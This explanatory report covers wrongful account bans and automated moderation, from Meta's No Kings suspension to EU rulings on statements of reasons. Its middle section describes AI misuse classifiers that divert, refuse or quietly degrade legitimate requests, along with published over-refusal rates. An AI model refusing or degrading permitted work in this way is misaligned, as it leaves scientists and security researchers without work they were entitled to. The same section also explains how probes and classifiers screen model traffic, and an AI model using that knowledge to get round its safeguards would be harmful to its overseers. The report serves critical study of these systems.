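On Sunday Stone wrote that Meta's network security systems had detected a tool that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags, and that its activity had risen about fourfold in intense bursts. Stone said the rapid requests "resembled automated bot traffic", according to a longer extract in Torff's *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports that an automated review found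 the suspension was a mistake about an hour after it began, and that full access returned at 5:33 p.m.

Press reports differ because some repeat Meta's first statement and others its second. In both versions the account looked like a bot, but in the first this was because of what it posted and in the second because of what it read. The second is more detailed and fits the organisers' objection, since an account can read without posting. But Meta stated its first explanation confidently and replaced it within a day, and outsiders can't check the new one against Instagram's traffic records.

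If the second explanation is correct, software was making the requests, as the detector found, but taking the whole account offline was a mistake. Slowing or blocking the tool's requests would have dealt with the traffic and let the organisers keep posting.

As this case shows, detectors that look for sudden changes can flag accounts just when their owners most need them. A protest group on its day of action, a charity after an earthquake and a band releasing an album all behave abnormally at those times. Four hours of restricted access would be a minor fault in most weeks, but here they took up the afternoon for which No Kings had been preparing.

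### Punished for a hijacker's posts

Owners can lose their accounts because of what a hijacker posts. This may have happened to JuneteenthNY, which organises one of Brooklyn's largest celebrations of Juneteenth, the holiday that marks the end of slavery in the United States. Meta deleted the group's accounts after hackers seized them. Meta's notice cited its policies on "child sexual exploitation, abuse, and nudity", according to *First Amendment Friday*, the newsletter of FACT, a group that JuneteenthNY's founder, Athenia Rodney, works with.

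If a hacker uploads an abuse image, a reviewer who checks only the image will uphold the ban on the account's owner, because the image breaks the rules whoever uploaded it. The ban would also count as correct in a precision figure based on relabelled posts. Login records could clear the owner, since they may show a new device, then a changed password, then the upload. Meta has those records, but owners often lose access to them along with the account. This is why the journalist who lost their Instagram and Threads accounts could neither confirm nor rule out hacking.

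In the spring of 2026, hackers exploited a flaw in Meta's AI support chatbot that let anyone reset the passwords of Instagram accounts. The attack affected about 34,000 accounts, according to *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), and the Obama White House's old account began posting messages that mocked Trump. The total doesn't show how many owners were then penalized for what the hackers posted.

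A service can't believe everyone who says their account was hacked, because people who share abuse images have every reason to say the same. But it can remove and report the image at once, freeze the account, and check the logins before deciding whether to delete years of someone's work. This takes more staff time than an automatic ban, but nobody can use the frozen account to do more harm while staff investigate.

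### Political bias or ordinary error

The campaign group Common Cause called the No Kings suspension "an alarming act of corporate censorship". Legum connects it to other Meta decisions that affected Trump's critics. In September 2026 Instagram suspended Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Meta also rejected advertisements for a documentary critical of Elon Musk, and later called both decisions mistakes. Two days before the No Kings suspension, a Brazilian court ordered Meta to stop restricting the reach of President Lula's accounts during an election in which Trump favoured his opponent. Meta blamed the restrictions on technical glitches.

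Legum also describes a possible motive. Meta gave $1 million to Trump's second inauguration and $5 million to his White House ballroom, and it paid $25 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over his own suspension. In October 2025, at the Justice Department's request, it shut down a Facebook page that reported sightings of immigration officers in Chicago. Legum asked Meta whether the administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings, and the company didn't answer that question.

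Stroebele Romero reports that bans in Germany often affect queer and progressive accounts, and that several Berlin clubs lost their Instagram pages in spring 2026. Ballweber (2026), in *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte*, reports that Instagram blocked a Spanish theatre's advertisement for a Virginia Woolf play because the play is considered feminist, and that Meta later called the decision faulty.

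Lists like these are weak evidence of targeting because journalists report bans on protest movements but rarely report bans on florists. Suppose Meta wrongly disabled 40,000 accounts a year and one in 200 belonged to a political group or campaigner. Chance alone would produce 200 such cases a year, nearly four a week, which is enough for a reporter to compile a long list of victims from either side.

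People with no obvious political profile describe very similar bans. *This Mom's Last Post Was a Family Walk*, from the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, describes a mother whom Instagram banned without saying what triggered the decision. It also mentions people falsely accused of child exploitation over pictures of cars and art. Camille Hanson, another person in the New York Times investigation, taught English. Thomas Gericke, a business consultant, told Stroebele Romero that the AI bans people for the wildest reasons.

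Ordinary error can still affect some groups more than others. Commercial classifiers too often flag reclaimed slurs and innocent posts about LGBTQ+ people, and software that looks for nudity may wrongly flag a club's party photographs. Activists often post in bursts, share one login among many volunteers and attract complaints from organised opponents. Queer and political accounts could therefore be wrongly banned more often than others without anyone at Meta intending it. The people affected may see little difference between unequal error and deliberate suppression, but fixing the first requires better tests and different thresholds, while addressing the second requires finding out who gave the order.

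The most serious allegation of deliberate interference comes from Brazil. Ballweber cites media reports that Meta employees had admitted to limiting the reach of Lula's posts while the platform recommended his challenger's. Meta rejects the allegation, which concerns the reach of posts rather than access to accounts.

Error is the more likely explanation in the No Kings case. Meta named a specific and plausible trigger, found the mistake through its own check within about an hour, and apologised the same day. The change of story and the unanswered question leave some doubt, especially because the evidence for the trigger comes from Meta.

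A fair test of the broader claim would compare left-wing and right-wing campaign groups with similar audiences and posting habits, and count how many on each side lost their accounts by mistake. Only the platforms have the records to do this. If progressive groups wrongly lost their accounts twice as often as comparable conservative ones, Meta could no longer explain the cases as isolated mistakes.

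## How misuse filters on AI services block legitimate users

Social networks use classifiers to screen what people post, but AI services can also use them to screen what people ask, before anyone has published or done anything. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to build a weapon may need the same facts about a virus, and a classifier that screens the conversation can't identify who is typing.

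### Where the filters sit and what a flag does

AI companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, so a refusal may come from the model itself. They also run separate classifiers on the user's request, the model's answer or both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models describes the classifiers used for cybersecurity. A simple classifier called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a conversation. If the probe flags a conversation, a second language model examines it, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block it.

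Anthropic tested these filters on a benchmark in which the model tries to build working attacks on part of the Chrome browser. The filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A filter could likewise interrupt someone who is well into testing a client's software with permission.

Some misuse shows up only across many requests. By default, Anthropic stores all traffic to and from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find this misuse and to identify false positives.

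The effect of a flag depends on how the person reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead, and the app shows a notice naming that model. Developers whose software uses the API, the interface through which programs send requests, receive a refusal with a category attached unless they have set up a fallback to another model. If Anthropic concludes that a user has broken its rules, it may also warn the user, or suspend or ban the account.

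### Which requests Fable 5 diverts

Anthropic released one model under two names on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Fable 5, which had more filters, went to everyone else. Fable 5's filters screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and promised to tell users whenever this happened.

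Another filter covered work on building frontier AI models. At launch, Fable 5 gave degraded answers to such prompts, according to *Behold Mythos!*, but within two days Anthropic had switched to diverting these prompts to a different model too. Users would find a worse answer much harder to notice than a message naming a different model.

Fable 5's biology filter was deliberately crude, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of diverted questions "sometimes comically" broad. The system also mistakenly diverted a request unrelated to laboratory work to a weaker model when exploringchatgpt, in *Anthropic Released Fable 5*, asked for a summary of Anthropic's own launch announcement. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports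 that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused or diverted some of their prompts.

Anthropic has since changed the filters several times, not always in users' favour. At the end of June it introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In August it relaxed the biology filter for everyday health questions, schoolwork and clinical tasks, but the filter still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. In September, Fable 5.1 began letting anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, but still diverted requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits and scanning compiled programs.

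The latest version, Fable 5.2, still diverts many cybersecurity and biology requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that in most applications, requests flagged for cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology go to Opus 5. Anthropic now recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, so a security researcher who chooses the newest model may get an answer from a model several versions old.

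That can be a large step down. In a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 9%. This gap is why Anthropic wants to keep the ability from criminals, but legitimate testers lose it too. The loss on ordinary programming is smaller. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports coding benchmark scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, two models that differ only in their filters.

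### What the published rates measure

Anthropic has published several figures on how often its filters and models turn people away. They measure different things.

| Figure | What Anthropic measured it on | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Early live use of Fable 5, June 2026 | Sessions with at least one diversion, justified or not |
| 0.01% | Harmless test prompts sent through the API | Prompts that Fable 5 declined |
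| 0.49% | Harmless test prompts on the claude.ai website | Prompts that Fable 5 declined |
| About 85% fewer | Tests of the new biology filter, August 2026 | Biology diversions, compared with launch |
| About 60% fewer | Claude Code, its programming tool, September 2026 | Interventions per session by the cybersecurity filter, compared with Fable 5 |

None of these figures is the false-positive rate on live traffic. The first comes closest to what users experience, but it counts requests that Anthropic meant to divert as well as those diverted by mistake.

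The second and third tests measure over-refusal, or declining a request that is sensitive but appropriate to answer. The test prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The over-refusal rate is about 50 times as high on claude.ai as through the API. The main difference between the two tests is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations on its website, so those instructions probably cause most of the refusals there. The older Opus 4.8 also declined 0.49% of the prompts on the website.

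Both rates can be low even when diversions are common. Anthropic ran the test with Fable 5's switching mechanism turned on, so a prompt that Opus 4.8 answered instead presumably counted as answered. A biologist who got the weaker model all day would then not appear in the over-refusal rate.

The 85% figure suggests how inaccurate the launch filter was. If the new filter allows 85% of what the old one diverted, at most 15% of the original biology diversions were requests that Anthropic still thinks it should divert. However, Anthropic later described the same figure as a fall in flags on "benign requests" about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim that would not support this calculation.

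Part of the 60% reduction comes from a rule change. Searching source code for vulnerabilities is no longer a reason to divert a request, so the filter would have intervened less often even if it had become no better at telling attackers from defenders. At the same time, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and expected to keep blocking some harmless uses.

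Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if the request falls outside the topics it means to restrict. When the filter blocks a vaccine developer's question about growing a virus, it is working as designed, even though a reasonable reader would see a legitimate scientist who can't use the product.

### Why averages hide the burden on specialists

Most people rarely ask an AI model about toxins or exploits, so average block rates mostly reflect their harmless sessions. These averages hide how often the same few professionals trigger the filters.

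Suppose a misuse filter interrupts 500 of a service's 10,000 sessions (5%) by diverting at least one request. Biologists and security researchers account for 200 of the 10,000 sessions, and the filter interrupts 180 of those (90%).

| | Sessions | Sessions with a diversion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists and security researchers | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 320 | 3.3% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

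If the company then improves the filter for everyday questions, and diversions among everyone else fall from 320 to 49, the overall rate drops to 2.3%, less than half of what it was. Nothing changes for the specialists. These numbers are invented, but the August update followed this pattern. Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't "usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Wrongful flags add up over a long task, as they do over a year of posts. An engineer whose AI agent takes hundreds of steps gives the filter hundreds of chances to misfire. The filters also intervened during AutomationBench, a test of ordinary business workflows. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored zero on the affected tasks, but doesn't say how many there were.

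### Vetted access as a remedy

One answer is to check who the user is and then relax the filters. Anthropic says it was already exempting some users in May 2025, after examining whether their organisation was legitimate and how well it protected its systems. It now runs two formal programmes, one for security work and one for the life sciences. These programmes are also the route to the Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

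Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer |
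| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, with US government involvement in the review | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team access needs a credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Without one, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. These rules shut out many freelancers, because a self-employed penetration tester can't apply for Red Team access as an individual, and a new one-person company without a credential would fail the age and staffing requirements.

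Anthropic also considers things an applicant can't change. An October 2026 version of the programme's page lists an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. The company is more cautious towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations.

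Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Approval doesn't remove the filters completely, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still be wrongly blocked. They can report these blocks through an escalation form, and Anthropic's team will review the specific block, according to an email from Anthropic (2026). The company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

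The process can work quickly. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes how its author was blocked one morning under an earlier version of the programme, applied, and was approved about three hours later. The author thought the initial block was right, but noticed that early approvals seemed to favour people with public work tied to a known organisation, which would make approval harder for a skilled researcher who has published nothing.

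George Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, describes Anthropic's as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but these programmes mean they now also depend on access to models, and Anthropic and OpenAI help decide who gets it. A firm rejected by mistake could therefore lose business as well as time.

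### Banned accounts and appeals

A ban ends all access, rather than diverting a single request. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Earlier counts come from pages that Anthropic (2025) published in February 2025 and updated that August. The figures for late 2025 come from *Public Data. Public Sources*, a copy of the company's figures on the campaign site No AI Lockout.

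| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Users appealed close to 3.5% of bans in both periods, so a greater tendency to appeal doesn't explain the higher overturn rate. Either Anthropic made more mistakes per ban or it became more willing to reverse them.

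The company may also have counted a broader set of bans. Its 2025 pages refer to violations of its usage policy, while the 2026 page adds its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. Many of the banned accounts could also be fake. Anthropic says that organisations trying to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts, whose owners have little reason to appeal. As with YouTube's removals in 2020, the true number of mistakes probably lies between the 42,000 reversals and about 1.2 million, the total if every ban were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

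These figures don't separate bans for dangerous requests from bans for spam, fraud or living in an unsupported country. In a forum post titled *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, the author said that Anthropic had banned an entire organisation, which left its administrators unable to see its usage or bills. The author wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban, and got no reply to their enquiries. Nobody has confirmed the account, but fertiliser is a plausible trigger because it is an everyday subject in farming and can also be an ingredient in explosives.

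### Whether the caution is justified

Anthropic argues that failing to block a dangerous request could be catastrophic, while blocking a legitimate one is usually frustrating. It also says that dangerous and useful biology overlap. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Someone planning an attack can present their work as ordinary research.

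Someone who thinks missing a harmful request is 9,999 times as bad as flagging a harmless one should want the filter to act on any request with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, even if most flags are wrong. The argument is stronger when a slightly weaker model answers the flagged requests, because most people then lose little. Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

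One of Anthropic's experiments supports both the company's caution and its critics' objections. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with experts in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. With an unrestricted version of the model, two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can replace some scarce expertise, which would help honest scientists as much as attackers. Independent graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

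Critics of automated classifiers have their strongest case when misuse filters block legitimate users of AI services. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, and that AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned it would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. A diverted question about a blood test is frustrating, but the harm is more serious if a filter delays a treatment or keeps a hospital from patching its software. Any assessment of these filters should include those harms too.

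The risk of catastrophe also can't justify every flag. Reading a summary of a public announcement doesn't make anyone more dangerous, so blocking a request for one makes the service worse without making anyone safer. The risk is a much stronger reason to block requests about virology and exploit writing, but wrongful flags in those fields also harm legitimate users most. Vetted access reduces that harm for people who can prove who they are, so the caution is hardest to defend when it blocks people who have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them.

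## Why users are rarely told what they did wrong

When one of Anthropic's filters diverts a question to another model, the app names that model. People who lose a post or an account on a social network often learn less. Meta accused Fran Soza Martínez, the journalist in Berlin, of a violation without saying what it was, and TikTok gave Full Fact only the name of a broad category.

Sometimes a company can't give a short reason because no short reason explains the classifier's score. Sometimes the outcome depended on chance during training, so the reason has little to do with the post. And sometimes the company knows the reason but keeps it secret, usually for fear that abusers would learn from it.

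### What a score can explain

A keyword filter's decisions are easy to explain. When a Reddit bot removed a comment containing "entrenched", anyone could find the letters "tren" in the bot's keyword list. A trained classifier has no such list. The smaller version of RoBERTa, a language model that many toxicity classifiers build on, combines about 125 million learned numbers, and no single number represents a rule.

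Engineers can estimate which parts of a post mattered, for example by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the score falls. Suppose a classifier scores a comment 0.92 when it contains both "vermin" and "filth", 0.90 with only one of them and 0.10 with neither. Deleting either word alone lowers the score by only 0.02, so this method would suggest that neither mattered much, even though deleting both lowers it by 0.82.

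Another common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the words in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score. "Vermin" raises it by 0.80 if it comes first and by 0.02 if it comes second, so its value is (0.80 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.41. "Filth" gets the same value. Both methods are correct, but deletion shows what would have happened if the author had left out one word, while Shapley values divide the whole increase among the words. A 30-word post has more than a billion combinations of words to score, so in practice software estimates the values.

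Neither number is a reason in the ordinary sense. A user who complained about rats in their stairwell can't tell which rule they broke from the fact that the word "vermin" contributed 0.41 to the classifier's score.

Language models can cite a rule and explain a decision, but they may write the explanation to fit a decision they have already made, as Liu and colleagues' moderation model did. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed the same problem in a simpler setting by giving early language models sample multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and defended the choice without mentioning the pattern.

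The stated reason can also depend on which model a company uses. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares how often different models cite each rule in Bluesky's moderation policy. The models usually reached the same decision, and when they did, they cited similar rules. The correlation between Gemma 4's and Gemini 3.5's citations was 0.87 when they agreed about a post and 0.48 when they disagreed. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a model that approves a post will cite different rules from one that rejects it. But users most need a reliable reason when models disagree about their posts.

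### When chance in training decides

Two equally accurate classifiers can make mistakes on different posts. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how often this happens. They took the most accurate of eight popular open toxicity classifiers and retrained its base model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the training examples. They discarded five versions that performed worse than the original and compared the outputs of the other 35. They then repeated the experiment with a second classifier.

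| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Versions trained | 40 | 20 |
| Versions kept | 35 | 16 |
| Texts on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Texts on which an average pair of versions disagreed | 8.3% | 6.9% |

For about a third of the texts, then, the first classifier's decision could depend on the seed. A text counts as disputed if even one of the 35 versions classifies it differently from the rest, and the two percentages together imply that, on average, about five versions differed from the other 30 on a disputed text. Gomez and colleagues' comparison to a judge who flips a coin therefore overstates the randomness for a typical disputed text.

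The test texts were also unusually hard to classify. Several of the collections were designed to defeat classifiers, and the original model was right about only 58–83% of the texts, depending on the collection. Versions of a classifier would almost certainly disagree less often about ordinary posts. But difficulty doesn't explain every conflict, because the versions sometimes disagreed about texts that human annotators had judged unanimously.

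Conflicting verdicts were more common on some subjects than others. With the first classifier, the versions gave conflicting verdicts on 35% of texts targeting LGBTQ people and about 30% of those targeting women or men. With the second, conflicting verdicts were more than twice as common for racist texts as for texts targeting women or men.

Some classifier errors depend on the random number used to start training, which leaves a company with nothing useful to tell the user. Suppose 30 of 35 versions of a classifier, trained the same way except for that number, would approve a post, but the company happens to run one of the other five. The post is then rejected because of the starting number. The company may not know this, because the problem shows only when someone compares several versions.

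A company could train several versions of its classifier and send a post to a person when the versions disagree. If 14% of all possible versions would classify a post differently from the rest, five versions would catch about 53% of such posts (1 − 0.86^5 − 0.14^5), using roughly five times as much computing power as one.

Large language models can be unstable in a related way.

 

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that changing the structure of the written policy changed models' verdicts on the same items, though overall performance stayed statistically comparable. An edit meant only to tidy a policy document could therefore change which users are penalized.

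### What EU law requires platforms to explain

Even a company that can't explain a score knows which post it acted on, what it did and which rule it applied. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms' duties, requires it to pass this on in a statement of reasons. The duty covers removed and demoted posts, stopped payments, and suspended or closed accounts. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. A statement must include:

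- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts
- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a report
- whether software found the content or helped to make the decision
- the law or platform rule involved, and why the content breaks it
- how to challenge the decision, through the platform, a dispute body or a court

The statement must be as specific as reasonably possible, so that the user can use those remedies. It doesn't have to give a score or threshold, or explain how the classifier works. The Oversight Board has also called for detailed reasons.

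Article 17 of the DSA has few exceptions. Platforms don't owe users a statement of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which covers much spam, or when they act on certain official orders. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, notes that it has no general exception for cost or secrecy. He accepts that individual explanations could be very expensive at this scale and could help spammers and criminals. But he considers these worries mostly theoretical for now, because the major platforms seem to fall well short of what the law already requires.

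Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry lists the type of restriction, the category of violation, the legal or contractual ground, and whether detection and the decision were automated. It doesn't include the post, so readers can't check whether the decision was right.

Early studies of the database found heavy automation and unreliable entries. Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements from two months in late 2023. Software had found and decided most of the cases, yet X reported that it used no automation. One of the most common grounds was that content fell outside the "scope of the platform's service", from which an outsider can learn almost nothing. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million entries from eight social networks with the companies' transparency reports and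 found many inconsistencies, most in X's data. These studies cover the database's first months, and platforms may have improved their reporting since.

### Shadow bans and the case of Danny Mekić

A statement of reasons matters most when the user can't see the penalty. Users can notice when a post disappears, but a shadow ban leaves everything looking normal from their own account. Leerssen points out that some shadow bans are easier to prove than others. Anyone can check by searching whether a platform has removed an account from search, but a user whose posts are shown to fewer people sees only a fall in views, which could equally come from a slow week or a change in the recommendation system.

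X restricted Danny Mekić, a privacy activist and doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, in a way that is easier to detect than some others. On 11 October 2023 he posted a quotation warning that, under an EU plan to detect child abuse material, the chats of hundreds of millions of people would soon be scanned to find a relatively small number of criminals. The post linked to a news article whose headline contained "kinderporno", Dutch for child pornography. X's software flagged the post and restricted his whole account. His name no longer appeared as a suggestion when people typed it, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of users who didn't follow him.

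X didn't tell Mekić about the restriction, and he learned of it from other users two days later. Mekić, who paid for a Premium account, wrote to the company and received an automatic reply on 15 October saying that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". The next day X reviewed the post, found that it broke no rule and lifted the restriction, again without telling him.

X says it emailed him on 14 November. The email described in general terms how X's systems may restrict posts associated with child exploitation, and mentioned safeguards for journalists and researchers. He waited three months for an explanation of the five-day restriction, until X's lawyers told him on 12 January 2024 which post had caused it.

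Mekić sued without a lawyer, using a European procedure for small claims. On 5 July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had broken its contract with him. X relied on terms that let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, but the court held that those terms were unfair to consumers. It awarded him $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the time he was restricted.

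The court also found that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA. X didn't mention any restriction in its automatic reply, and its January letter didn't explain how far the restriction extended or how to challenge it. The court disregarded the November email because X couldn't prove that Mekić had received it, and added that the email was far too general in any case. X argued that it couldn't be expected to send such explanations given the number of posts on its platform, but the court replied that large platforms have greater obligations under the DSA.

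The District Court of Amsterdam found in its reasoning that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA, but it refused to declare the violation formally because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him and had not shown any harm. It therefore did not make the declaration that Golunova (2024) reports in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*. On similar grounds, it refused to order X to provide a statement of reasons. A platform can therefore avoid these orders by explaining itself after a user sues, and few users will sue. The court did order X to give Mekić an effective point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay.

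Mekić had also asked X for the personal data it held about him, and the same court ruled on that request on 4 July (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). The case fell under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which gives people extra rights when software alone makes a significant decision about them. X argued that its decision to restrict Mekić wasn't automated because people had set the system's parameters. The judge rejected this because nobody had taken part in the decision itself.

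The judge ruled that X should have informed Mekić as soon as it restricted him. X had one month to provide his data and explain the decision, or it would have to pay €4,000 a day. The order covered his records in Guano, X's internal log of every action taken on an account.

The court found that X's system selects posts by certain words, so the difficulty of explaining a score doesn't excuse X's silence. A few lines would have been enough: "Our software has temporarily hidden your account from search and from people who don't follow you. It reacted to the word 'kinderporno' in your post of 11 October, which may break our rules on child exploitation. Nobody has reviewed the post yet. You can object here, or go to a dispute body or a court."

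Leerssen reports that Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian politician, received €27,279 in damages under the GDPR over hidden restrictions by Meta, far more than Mekić won. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the court in Ghent found that Meta had not disclosed its automated decision-making, the logic behind it or its expected consequences.

### Which details would help an abuser

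After the 2024 ruling, X gave Mekić his Guano records with large parts blacked out. He had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). X said the rest would reveal trade secrets about its moderation, spam filters and advertising, and it appealed. Meanwhile, the lower court upheld penalty payments against the company, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports.

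The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted records and considered X's objections one by one. On 14 April 2026 it ruled mostly for Mekić. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes the court's reasoning. X couldn't explain how showing Mekić the content labels on his own account would help anyone evade its systems. The spam-filter data consisted of a few labels, some out of date. But the court let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions. Bot operators could use the times to learn how quickly X's systems react, and Mekić needed only the dates.

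The same test works for other details that a platform might disclose.

| Detail | Use to an abuser | Use to a wrongly flagged user |
|---|---|---|
| That a restriction exists | Small, since abusers can often check for themselves | Shows that there is something to appeal |
| The post and the rule | Usually small, since the banned subject is obvious | Makes it possible to explain what the post meant |
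| Whether a person was involved | Small | Gives grounds to ask for human review |
| Exact times of automated actions | Shows how fast the system reacts | Almost none beyond the date |
| The score and the threshold | Shows how much to change before trying again | Small, except to an expert testing the system |
| The full list of watched words or hashes | A guide to avoiding detection | None beyond the match in their own post |

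Article 17 requires platforms to disclose the restriction, the facts and rule behind it, and any use of automation. It doesn't require them to disclose scores, thresholds or word lists. The argument for secrecy is therefore strong for those details but weak for most of what users need.

Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) made a similar case in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an unpaid expert opinion supporting Mekić. They argue that Guano records the results of moderation but not the logic behind them. Working out that logic would usually take repeated large-scale tests, and the detection methods change often. It is also unsurprising that X looks for the word "kinderporno". The three researchers hadn't seen the redacted records and acknowledge that they couldn't rule out every risk.

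The case for secrecy is stronger when someone can compare many notices. A spammer with 1,000 accounts could vary each post slightly, collect 1,000 explanations and learn which versions pass. Irion and colleagues answer that abusers will hesitate to request their data, because X may ask them to prove who they are. But that deterrent doesn't apply to notices that a platform has to send automatically.

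From October 2024 to March 2025, X reported taking about 4.5 million moderation actions in the Netherlands, 97% of them automated measures against spam and platform manipulation. Irion and colleagues use these figures to show that little of this work enforces criminal law. The figures also show that most penalties fall on accounts that could learn from a detailed notice. Article 17's exception already covers many of these accounts, but not, for example, those that manipulate the platform for political ends. The actions that don't target spam or manipulation come to roughly 650 a day, so cost is a poor reason not to explain them.

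In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the appeal ruling applies existing law and doesn't reinterpret it. On her reading, companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

### How far the right to an explanation reaches

In February 2025, the EU's highest court set out what an explanation of an automated decision must contain, in a case about credit scoring. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She wanted to know how the firm had reached that rating.

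The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how an automated decision system works and how it produced the result in their case. According to Irion and colleagues, the explanation must be more than a general description of the algorithm, and a non-expert must be able to understand it. The company doesn't have to disclose the mathematical formula. If it believes an answer would expose trade secrets, it can give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's in that case.

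The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This would have been simple for Mekić, because X would not have restricted him if he had left out one word. It is harder for the comment with "vermin" and "filth". Removing either word alone leaves the score almost unchanged, so the company would have to explain that the comment's author needed to remove both. With a classifier that weighs hundreds of features, many different sets of changes might have reversed the decision, and the company would have to choose which to mention.

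The right in this ruling applies only when software alone makes a decision that has legal effects or affects someone to a similar degree. Rechtbank Amsterdam found that the restriction on Mekić qualified because he used his account professionally and an association with child abuse could have had grave consequences for him. Permanent loss of a business account is much more likely to qualify than the deletion of a joke, which probably wouldn't.

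A decision can also fall outside this right if a human reviewed it. In the Amsterdam judge's view, a reviewer counts only if they have the authority to change the decision and consider all the relevant information. Merely confirming the software's decision wouldn't be enough, but a user can rarely tell which kind of review took place.

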